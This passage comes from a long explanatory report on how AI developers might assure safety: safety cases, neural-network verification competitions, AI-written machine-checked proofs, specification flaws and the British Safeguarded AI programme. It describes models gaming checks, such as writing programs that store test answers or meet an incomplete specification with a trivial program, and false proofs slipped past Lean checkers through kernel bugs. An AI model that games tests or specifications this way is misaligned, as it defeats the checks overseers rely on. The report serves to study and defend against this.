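People also disagreed about learning from use after the incidents. The incidents did not cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards afterwards, which is how the approach should work. But David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's safety policy and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned and wrote that "the time for trial and error is over". The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports that he wants safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. Lehane (2026) had already promised in *The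 AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop work on any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Both sides accept that some failures are too serious to learn from. They disagree mainly about whether OpenAI can tell in advance which model will produce one.

OpenAI gave its most detailed answer on September 28, 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can easily become as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

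Under the proposal, someone outside the team that wrote the case would write a dissent, looking for holes in the case and estimating the risk independently. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review both documents. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, any one of these leaders could veto the run. The dissent is a sensible protection against safety that exists only on paper, although everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model.

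The proposal partly answers the complaint of Feakins and colleagues that safety cases start too late, but it covers only part of a model's life. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and not to the model's later use, inside or outside the company. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI proposed in December that all developers show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold, but it did not specify who would enforce this.

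How well developers test their arguments matters as much as whether they write them down. Anthropic had planned to use deliberately misaligned models to thoroughly test its arguments that its models are aligned. In October 2026 it reported that it had done such tests and published the results, but less extensively than it had intended. It retired the goal while it reconsidered which goals would be most effective.

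Some critics think that even a complete version would fall short. The blogger known as thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls OpenAI's list far better than current practice, but doubts that doing everything on it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* explains why a list might fail. Developers can write down the dangers they foresee and watch for warning signs of each, but a system smarter than people may do something that nobody could have foreseen. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned that such systems could cause human extinction.)

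World models can have the same gaps. A firm limit on which computers an agent can reach depends less on foresight, because it would block many attacks that nobody had imagined. Engineers can also try to prove that the limit holds.

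## What can be proved about a large neural network

Researchers have been proving properties of smaller neural networks for about a decade, but people on both sides of the debate doubt that anyone can prove much about a network with billions of weights. If the existing methods worked on frontier models, developers could prove some properties of the model itself and would depend less on gatekeepers, monitors and tests.

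### From one input to a whole range

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A typical artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. A test runs the network on one input and gets one output. A verifier takes a range of inputs and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain every output those inputs can produce.

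Here is a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 - x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 - x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Suppose each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the requirement is that y never exceeds 0.3. The simplest method treats each quantity separately:

1. The difference x1 − x2 is lowest when x1 is 0.4 and x2 is 0.6, and highest the other way round. It therefore lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and so does x2 − x1.
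2. Each neuron turns negative values into zero, so h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 0.2.
3. Their sum, y, lies between 0 and 0.4.

This is correct but too weak to prove the requirement. For y to reach 0.4, x1 would have to exceed x2 by 0.2 while x2 exceeded x1 by 0.2. The ranges don't reflect that both neurons depend on the same two inputs.

The verifier can recover this fact by splitting the problem into two cases. If x1 is at least as large as x2, then h2 is zero and y equals x1 − x2, which is at most 0.2. If x1 is smaller than x2, then h1 is zero and y equals x2 − x1, which is also at most 0.2. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 0.2 and the requirement holds. The bound is exact, because inputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.2. Those inputs would be a counterexample to a requirement that y never exceed 0.15.

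For an image classifier, the ranges might allow each pixel to become slightly brighter or darker, and the requirement might be that the correct label always keeps the highest score.

### Why the cases multiply

A neuron needs splitting only if its total could be either positive or negative. If x1 were between 0.5 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.3 and 0.4, x1 would always be larger and there would be nothing to split. But each neuron that does need splitting can double the number of cases. Ten of them can give up to 1,024 cases, 30 up to about a billion, and 300 up to about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

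Good verifiers avoid most of these cases. One way is to replace each neuron's bent graph with straight lines above and below it. If a neuron's total z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, its output is never above the line z/2 + 0.1. In the example, this gives

h1 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.1

h2 ≤ (x2 − x1)/2 + 0.1

When the verifier adds these together, the differences cancel and leave y ≤ 0.2, so it doesn't need to split any neurons. This method, called *linear bound propagation*, works this well here because the example is tiny. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the real graphs build up from layer to layer, so the verifier has to split some neurons. It then calculates new bounds for each case and drops any case that already meets the requirement, a procedure called *branch and bound*.

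Verification probably can't be made fast for every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzles resemble the earlier one about two statements and four conditions, but have up to 100 statements. Each network can reach a certain output only if its puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier for all networks would also be a fast solver for all such puzzles. Most computer scientists believe no such solver exists. This limit applies only to the worst case, and in 2025 three verifiers solved all 100 of the test problems.

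### What the best verifiers can do

Researchers have held the competition every year since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A tool can prove the requirement, find a counterexample or do neither. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 questions, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Like the winner in 2025, it combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that never splits a problem into smaller ones, produced 544 proofs, though it also ran on a machine without a graphics processor.

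The 94 percent figure can mislead, because nearly a third of the questions concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) each. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, break the results down by type of network. The table shows α,β-CROWN's 2025 results for some of these types.

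| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

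The aircraft networks show how much verifiers have improved. These networks output turning advice for pilots, and one requirement is that they never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. When researchers first verified them, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools completed all 186 checks with a limit of about two minutes per check.

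How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGG16 is by far the largest, and α,β-CROWN answered all 18 questions about it but failed on more than a third of the questions about vision transformers less than a thousandth of the size. Some of the VGG16 questions allow only one pixel to change, which fixes whether most neurons are on or off. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer questions, had also left out the easy ones, so the tool's success rate would be higher with those included.

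Transformers, including language models, pose a further difficulty because their attention mechanism multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. If a lies between −1 and 1, then a × a lies between 0 and 1, but a calculation that treats the two factors as unrelated gives a range of −1 to 1. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier.

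Making a network easier to verify can also make it less accurate. The 2026 competition included image classifiers that researchers had trained to be easy to verify. One labeled 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and for 66 percent α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stayed correct if every pixel changed by up to 2 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, labeled only 57 percent of images correctly, with proofs for 35 percent. Widening the first network raised its accuracy to 85.4 percent but lowered the share of images with proofs to 60 percent and more than doubled the number of questions on which the verifier ran out of time. If this pattern holds generally, changes that make a network more useful can also make it harder to verify.

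### Whether to believe the verifier

Most of these proofs lack the small, independent checker described at the start. When a tool reports that a requirement holds, the organizers generally have no certificate to check, so they have to trust a large, complicated program. They can easily check a counterexample, though, by running the network on it.

This trust is sometimes misplaced. One set of questions in 2025 contained 50 false requirements, each with a hard-to-find counterexample. One tool reported 18 of them as proved, and another reported 12. In 2026 NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one such answer.

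Rounding also causes problems, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers but computers round them. In 2025 the organizers found inputs that violated a requirement on one machine and met it on another. The proofs about differential privacy failed for the same reason. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to supply a checkable proof, and several groups have already developed ways to produce such proofs.

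AI may speed up the writing of verifiers, though perhaps not verification itself. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It finished second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, and had no recorded errors in the main track.

### The gap in size

The largest network in the competition, VGG16, has 138 million parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so any comparison relies partly on estimates. The widely repeated figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, comes from reports that OpenAI has never confirmed. Some developers of open models do publish sizes, including the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about one trillion parameters.

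A model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times larger than VGG16 and 13 million times larger than the largest of the vision transformers. Models like Kimi K2 use only a small part of their parameters for each word, but a verifier would still have to consider every part that some input in the range could activate.

The competition's results may understate what is possible, because the most powerful machine available had a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. A trillion parameters would fill 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each. A frontier developer could spend far more on hardware, but better methods would matter much more than bigger computers. If each undecided neuron doubles the work, a million times more computing power would handle only about 20 more of them.

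The range of inputs is also much larger for a chatbot. Image verifiers usually check small changes to one picture, whereas a useful guarantee for a chatbot would have to cover every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, there are 10^50 possible prompts that are ten words or fragments long. Each word of the reply also becomes part of the input for the next, so the verifier would have to account for every possible conversation.

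### Shorter proofs from understanding

One way to avoid all these cases is to find out how a network does its job and base the proof on that. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behavior.

Researchers trained very small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on each one's accuracy. If the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 possible lists, or about 17 million. Running a network on all of them would prove how often it is right without requiring any understanding of how it works.

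The researchers found that such a network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it to the output. A proof can use this by showing first that a larger number always attracts more attention than a smaller one, and then that the copying works even when the other numbers interfere as much as possible. These checks involve only two or three numbers at a time, and there are only about 260,000 combinations of three.

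Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally required a better understanding of the network, and proofs based on more faithful explanations of what the network did guaranteed higher accuracy. This gives interpretability researchers a strict test, because a plausible but wrong explanation will not produce a good guarantee.

The main obstacle, much as in the example with two neurons, is that an explanation never accounts for everything in the weights, and the proof has to cover the worst case for whatever is left over. Suppose 100 unexplained parts can each raise or lower a score by 0.01. If these changes are random, they mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.1, but the proof has to allow for a shift of 1. In a large model, these allowances could easily make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

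Later work has extended the method to other small networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, a task with only 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. The saving is modest, and trying every input is already easy for a problem this small.

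No comparable proof seems to exist for a full-size language model. Researchers have explained parts of such models, but an explanation that is usually right is not a proof. Duong, Le and Nguyen, some of whom develop NeuralSAT, are working toward a method called ZonoGPT for calculating bounds for large GPT models.

### Even an instant verifier needs a question

If a verifier could settle any exact question about any network in a second, some guarantees would be available immediately. For example, a developer could check whether any prompt of up to 1,000 words raises a chatbot's probability of revealing a particular password above a chosen limit. The question has to be about probability because a language model usually gives every possible next word at least a tiny chance. Size is the only obstacle to verifying this requirement.

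But the developer could not ask whether the chatbot ever gives harmful advice without first defining "harmful" in terms of the text it produces. The developer could train a second network to score replies for harmfulness, and require that no reply ever gets a high score. This requirement is exact, so the instant verifier could determine whether the chatbot meets it. A proof would guarantee low scores but not harmless replies. If the second network gave a low score to a nerve gas recipe written as a poem, the chatbot could supply that recipe and still meet the requirement.

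The competition's sentence classifiers show that this problem arises even in networks small enough to verify completely. Some of them are meant to recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Nobody can list every way of asking, so the researchers did the following:

1. They collected example questions and produced variations of each, by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase it.
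2. Another network, which nobody verified, turned each variation into a list of 30 numbers.
3. For each original question, they found the smallest range for each number that covered all the variations.
4. The requirement was that the classifier give the right answer everywhere within those ranges.

A proof of this covers every combination of numbers in the ranges, including many that match none of the variations. But a user might ask in a way nobody thought of, and the resulting numbers might fall outside the ranges. The ranges could also include the numbers for a sentence that means something else, and the classifier would then have to give a wrong answer to meet the requirement. Verifying the classifier faster would not fix either problem.

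The requirement for the aircraft networks, by contrast, can be exact because distance, direction and speed are already numbers. Requirements for agents can also be exact when their tasks are simple enough. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that must eventually deliver a package and never collide with anyone. *Temporal logic*, a formal language with symbols for "eventually" and "always", can express this requirement in one line, though a proof that the robot meets it would still rely on a model of the warehouse.

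So progress in verifying larger models and progress in specifying what to prove are much more useful together than separately. A verifier that could handle frontier models would help with exact requirements, such as those involving passwords, but not with most of what people fear from chatbots. Even with a perfect definition of harm, nobody could yet prove that a frontier model avoids it, though the definition would be very useful for training and testing.

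### What researchers think could become practical

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) concludes that methods for proving quantitative limits on a system's behavior are neither common nor practical for frontier AI, and that they cannot currently give strong assurances about how a frontier system will behave. The Consensus came out of a meeting that Singapore organized in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of frontier developers and government safety institutes, all speaking for themselves.

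This judgement carries extra weight because Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, were on the steering committee, but it is a summary of expert opinion, not the result of a new experiment. Some developers already use interpretability techniques to supplement their safety tests and to monitor models as they run, but the Consensus calls it unclear how much practical value these techniques add to simpler ones.

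The contributors still want research on quantitative guarantees, which they think could eventually offer assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. They suggest proving specific properties of AI-written code, of the software that connects a model to its tools, and of the measures that contain the model. They also mention turning learned algorithms into ordinary code, building verifiable models of how an AI affects its surroundings, and assembling systems from smaller verified parts.

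Most of these proposals avoid the need to verify a frontier model's weights. Turning learned algorithms into code does start from the weights, but has so far worked only for small networks. Proofs about code and containment need the least new science, because engineers can already specify many of the properties exactly. Their main obstacle has been the amount of work it takes to write the proofs.

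## How far AI has lowered the cost of proof

Before AI could help, proving a program correct usually took far more work than writing it. The best-known case is seL4, a kernel (the part of an operating system that controls the hardware on behalf of every other program) proved to limit which parts of memory a program can reach. Klein and colleagues (2009) reported that its roughly 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly took about 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof ran to some 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into reusable tools and methods. At that rate, a specialist verified about two lines of C per working day.

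Klein and colleagues proved that the C code behaves as specified, whatever requests programs make. This rules out crashes and many common security holes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. They assumed the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Later work extended the proofs to the compiled program and to security properties, for example that one program cannot alter another's data without permission. The proofs still do not cover secrets that leak through the time an operation takes.

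DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid hackers to test how much protection such proofs give. Its HACMS programme, which began in 2012, rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the hackers could study the source code and had weeks to work. In one test they started with control of the part of the system that ran the camera, but could not get from there to the flight controls. The programme's engineers had verified the kernel that kept the parts separate and some other critical components, but not all of the helicopter's software, and nobody had proved that the helicopter would fly safely.

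In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, recalls that when he worked at Microsoft, proving a program free of bugs cost ten times as much as building it. For seL4 the ratio was about nine. Such proofs were therefore worth doing only in critical areas such as cryptography.

### Propose, check, try again

AI changes this because most of the cost was the labor of finding proofs, and a machine can check a proof no matter who found it. Having an AI write code together with a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification is called *vericoding*. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, a paper whose authors include Tegmark, used a simple loop:

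1. The language model receives a specification, with gaps where the code and the proof should go.
2. It fills in the gaps.
3. One program searches the answer for known ways of cheating, such as the Lean command "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof.
4. The verification tool checks the rest. If it accepts the proof, the task is done.
5. Otherwise the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually up to five attempts in all.

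A bad model wastes time in this loop, but it cannot get a wrong program accepted unless the checker or the specification is faulty. A test suite offers much weaker protection, and the difference grows with the number of attempts. Suppose that in 100 attempts a model typically writes one correct program and two wrong ones that pass all the tests. If the developer keeps the first program that passes, that program will be wrong two times out of three. A sound proof checker would reject both wrong programs, so extra attempts only give the model more chances to be right.

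A model can also write a program just to pass the tests. If it is given tests that sort the lists 3, 1, 2 and 5, 4, it can write a program that stores those two answers and does nothing else. For this reason, Bursuc and colleagues withheld unit tests from the models and ran the tests only after the proof had passed. A proof that covers every possible list rules out this shortcut, because no program can store the answers for infinitely many lists.

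### From single functions to whole programs

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and used the 10,868 that passed their quality checks. They ran commercial models with no special training.

| Language | Specifications collected | Left after quality checks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 2,334 | 82% |
| Verus (for programs in Rust) | 2,334 | 2,166 | 44% |
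| Lean | 7,141 | 6,368 | 27% |

The tasks and tools differed between languages, so the rates do not show that Lean proofs are three times as hard. Nearly two-thirds of the Lean tasks came from a collection that had no counterpart in Dafny or Verus, and some of those tasks require several functions that work together. Dafny and Verus also use automatic solvers to fill in many proof steps, whereas someone working in Lean has to spell out more of them.

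Most tasks ask for a single function. One task is to add two binary numbers of any length, a problem for which Tegmark's group had written a Dafny proof by hand. Its specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to equal the sum of the inputs. Also giving the models a description in English made no significant difference. The success rate on an easier task, writing a proof for an existing Dafny program, rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

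Real software has many parts that depend on one another, so a change to one function can break proofs elsewhere. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 multi-part projects adapted from real software, including blockchain protocols, distributed systems and security-critical code. Together the projects have 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. In one small example, a bank's ledger must give each newly created account a balance of zero. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects. Every agent failed on the same ten projects, even when the researchers supplied working code and asked only for the proofs.

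An agent failed a project if it left even one specification unproved. A project has 63 specifications on average, so an agent that proved each with 99 percent probability, independently of the others, would complete an average project only about half the time. The actual failures were clustered, and on the hardest projects the best agent proved nothing. Ye and colleagues found that the agents tackled each specification separately, although these projects needed a library of intermediate results that many proofs could share. Letting the agents write their own code helped on some projects, because they could choose a simpler method that was easier to verify. On harder ones, they rewrote code in ways that broke proofs they had already finished.

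These results date from August 2026, and newer models may well do better. They still mark a large change from seL4, a single system that took experts years to verify. Outside benchmarks, AI produced the verified version of zlib in about a week, with 32,000 lines of proof, according to AI Engineer (2026). Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, reported in July that Microsoft has used Lean to verify algorithms in SymCrypt, a cryptographic library in Microsoft's products.

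Proof can get much cheaper while the share of software that has a proof falls, because AI has also made code cheaper to write, and code without a proof still costs less than code with one. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile Linux, but nobody was verifying it.

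### What happened in mathematics

The largest machine-written proofs are about mathematics. Hales led the effort to turn his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, into a form that a computer could check, which took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had done the same for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had planned to spend five years formalizing that proof, and de Moura says that Buzzard laughed in April when asked whether AI would help.

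Years of human work can't be compared directly with days of machine time, and the line counts are misleading too, because AI writes long proofs. When the company Math Inc. used AI to formalize a result about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, the proof was about 500,000 lines long, and the company later cut it to 200,000. Both projects also started from proofs that people had already found and written down. Even so, the saving in human labor is enormous.

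In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, hundreds of them with Lean code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard explains that a paper can come with Lean code without its main theorem having been checked. Of some 290 results that came with code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has no reason to think that the remaining code would fail a proper check. The papers without code carry an additional risk of error, and a sign error has already invalidated three of them.

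Then, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional written proof. Early news reports did not settle whether the proof was correct. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* noted that Alpöge did not mention any outside check, that Anthropic had not commented publicly, and that a review could take weeks.

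It took a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which Lean FRO endorsed, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. They had checked four things:

1. **The statement.** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the human project that produced it, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had chosen what to prove.
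2. **The build.** Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
3. **The match.** Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement from Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same.
4. **The proof.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. They read a file that contained only the proof, so any malicious code in the original could not interfere with them.

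According to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), some checks were still running on November 22, including a repeat run through Lean's official kernel, but the completed ones had found no errors. The reports therefore conflict mostly because they were written at different times. The proof has passed checks by people outside Anthropic. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay the million dollars it offers for a solution. Its president says the prize rules predate AI (International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)).

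The mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof. Even so, checking it was quick. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, one checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes using 80 threads at once, which comes to about 37 hours of work for a single thread. This strongly supports Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that people can rely on an AI's proof even if they can't follow the proof or trust the AI.

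Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is weaker evidence about software than about mathematics. Specialists had agreed on a short statement of the hypothesis long before Claude proved it, but most programs have no short, agreed statement of what to prove.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Somebody who wants a verified sorting program has to say exactly what sorting is. A natural first attempt is that no number in the output may be larger than the number after it. Here is a program that provably satisfies this for every possible input:

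```
sort(list):
    return an empty list
```

An empty list has no numbers in the wrong order, so the checker accepts the proof. The specification does not require the output to contain the numbers from the input.

Requiring the output to be as long as the input does not fix this, because a program given 3, 1, 1 could return 0, 0, 0. If the specification also required the input and output to contain the same distinct numbers, the program could still return 1, 3, 3, which is in order and the right length but has lost a 1 and gained a 3. The specification needs to require that each number appear in the output exactly as many times as in the input.

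A program can meet even this specification and still be useless. It might try every arrangement of the list until it finds one in order. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements, and at a billion per second the program could take 77 years. If the program sorts customer records by surname, the owner may also want customers with the same surname to stay in their previous order, and the specification would have to include that requirement too.

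A human programmer who received the first specification would probably write a proper sorting program anyway, because people know what sorting is for. Developers who reward an AI system for satisfying the checker encourage it to find the easiest program that passes, so omissions that were harmless with human programmers become dangerous. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications in a random sample that allowed trivial solutions. Some had lost a condition when a language model translated them from one programming language to another, and others were incomplete because the people who wrote them had left something out.

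Ordinary tests are a good defense here. Anyone who ran the first program on 3, 1, 2 would see the empty list and know something was wrong.

Mistakes in mathematics often show up in another way, when the proof fails. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Trying to prove this version would expose the error. In software, forgetting a requirement usually makes the proof easier. The first sorting specification has a one-line solution because it requires so little. Finding a proof is therefore some evidence that a mathematical statement is right, but much weaker evidence that a software specification is complete.

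Mathematicians can also make the second kind of error. In September, OpenAI announced that it had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Checkers accepted the proof, but mathematicians continued to argue about whether the theorem answers the Clay Institute's question.

### The cost of reading specifications

Some specifications are too long for anyone to check casually. seL4's was about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of its C code. The company Axiom used AI to produce a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is famously long. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that a person would have to read to know what the theorem means. AI wrote those too, and he has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. Another project needed more than 10,000 lines just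 to state the Hodge conjecture.

AI can do part of the auditing. Ye and colleagues let agents challenge the benchmark by proving either that no program could meet a specification or that the supplied code violated it. This uncovered several errors that human reviewers had missed, and because each challenge came with a proof, nobody had to trust the agent. The method finds specifications that demand too much or contradict each other. It would not catch the sorting specification, because a program can meet it.

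Breaking a correct program on purpose can reveal requirements missing from its specification. If a sorting program that drops the last number still satisfies the specification, the specification is too weak. *DafnyCert* (2026) attempts to certify how strong a Dafny specification is. Such methods can compare a specification with a program or with written documentation, but somebody still has to decide what the software is for. This takes a minute for a sorting program, but for a bank's software, people who want different things could argue for months.

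Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was trustworthy because experts had spent years building and reviewing the library. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's help but fear that a rush to formalize everything would do lasting damage. Software developers have the same reason for caution. If AI can produce a million lines of definitions in a week, human review will fall behind unless projects limit how much people must read.

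Projects can also verify only part of a program and leave users unsure which functions the proofs cover. In February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software published *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from the company CE Labs. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the code it had verified. The two companies are in an angry dispute, but both claims can be true if the vulnerabilities were in code that the proofs did not cover.

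### When the checker is wrong

The checker itself needs maintenance, especially now that people can use AI to look for its faults. In July 2026, Lean FRO fixed two bugs in Lean's kernel within a week. Either bug could have let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Exploiting that bug required running hostile code alongside the kernel, and the tool that Lean FRO recommends for checking suspicious proofs was not affected.

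The second bug was worse because it could get past that tool as well. Ramana Kumar discovered it and used it to "prove" the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, as a publicity stunt for his company. The independent checker nanoda did not share this bug but had another, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both, as Lean FRO's notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explain. Using two checkers is therefore less safe than it sounds if an attacker can study both.

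People who looked at Kumar's Collatz proof could see the trick, and so could Claude. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong essay, predicts that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. The best protection so far is a checker that has itself been proved correct. Two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Relying on them still means trusting set theory, the hardware and whatever checked that formal proof, but mathematicians have better reasons to trust all of these than a large program written last year.

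So far, these faults have taken little work to fix. Developers repair a kernel once for all its users, whereas every new program needs its own specification.

### Why the proof says nothing about its author

Proofs about code, however easy to produce, are not proofs about the network that wrote it. Suppose Claude writes a sorting program and proves that it meets the full specification. The proof holds no matter who wrote the code, as with the program for bank transfers, so people can't use it to tell whether Claude is trustworthy.

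The next request may also be for something without a specification, such as a letter or a business plan, which leaves the generate-and-check loop with nothing to check against. Today's verifiers also can't handle the network's own weights.

Tegmark hopes to move knowledge out of networks and into provable code. He conjectures that more intelligent networks can convert a larger share of their knowledge, so a near-superintelligent system could convert much of what it knows. Progress in vericoding makes proving such code more plausible than when he and Omohundro first proposed it, but does not supply the missing specifications.

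Skill at proof may not carry over to describing the world, either. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. World models could then remain hard to build even as proofs became easier to produce.

Reducing the work that proofs require helps most with the software around a neural network. Verifying a small kernel took twenty person-years, which was a good reason to leave nearly everything else unverified, but that reason is getting weaker. A developer could put an AI agent inside a verified container, as the HACMS engineers did with the camera software, and prove that the agent can reach only the machines on an approved list. The proof would not show that what the agent sends to those machines is harmless.

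## What became of the Safeguarded AI programme

Progress in AI has also changed the British programme that set out to build gatekeepers for real industries. ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple wanted to show that people could use powerful AI under mathematical guarantees and still profit from it. ARIA has since dropped most of that demonstration and turned to proving that ordinary software is secure.

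### The plan in 2024

Dalrymple divided the work into three parts and aimed each at a common objection:

1. *Nobody can specify safety in the real world.* Mathematicians and programmers would create a language for world models, specifications and proofs, with tools that experts on power grids or epidemics could use without being mathematicians.
2. *An AI with a proof couldn't compete.* Machine-learning researchers would adapt frontier models to do most of the work of building a gatekeeper. In simulation, a controller with a proof would have to perform better than uncertified ones and cope better when things went wrong.
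3. *Nobody would use it.* Teams in fields such as energy, telecommunications and clinical trials would get an organization to put a system with a gatekeeper into everyday operation.

Dalrymple also hoped the demonstrations would create a scientific consensus that would let rivals agree to use frontier AI only in systems with quantitative guarantees. He thought this could work if such systems made the world safe from rogue AI within 15 years and meanwhile produced more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI.

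He supported this with a simple game between two players. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both, and winning the race with unrestricted AI that turns out to be safe is worth 1. Dalrymple assumed that:

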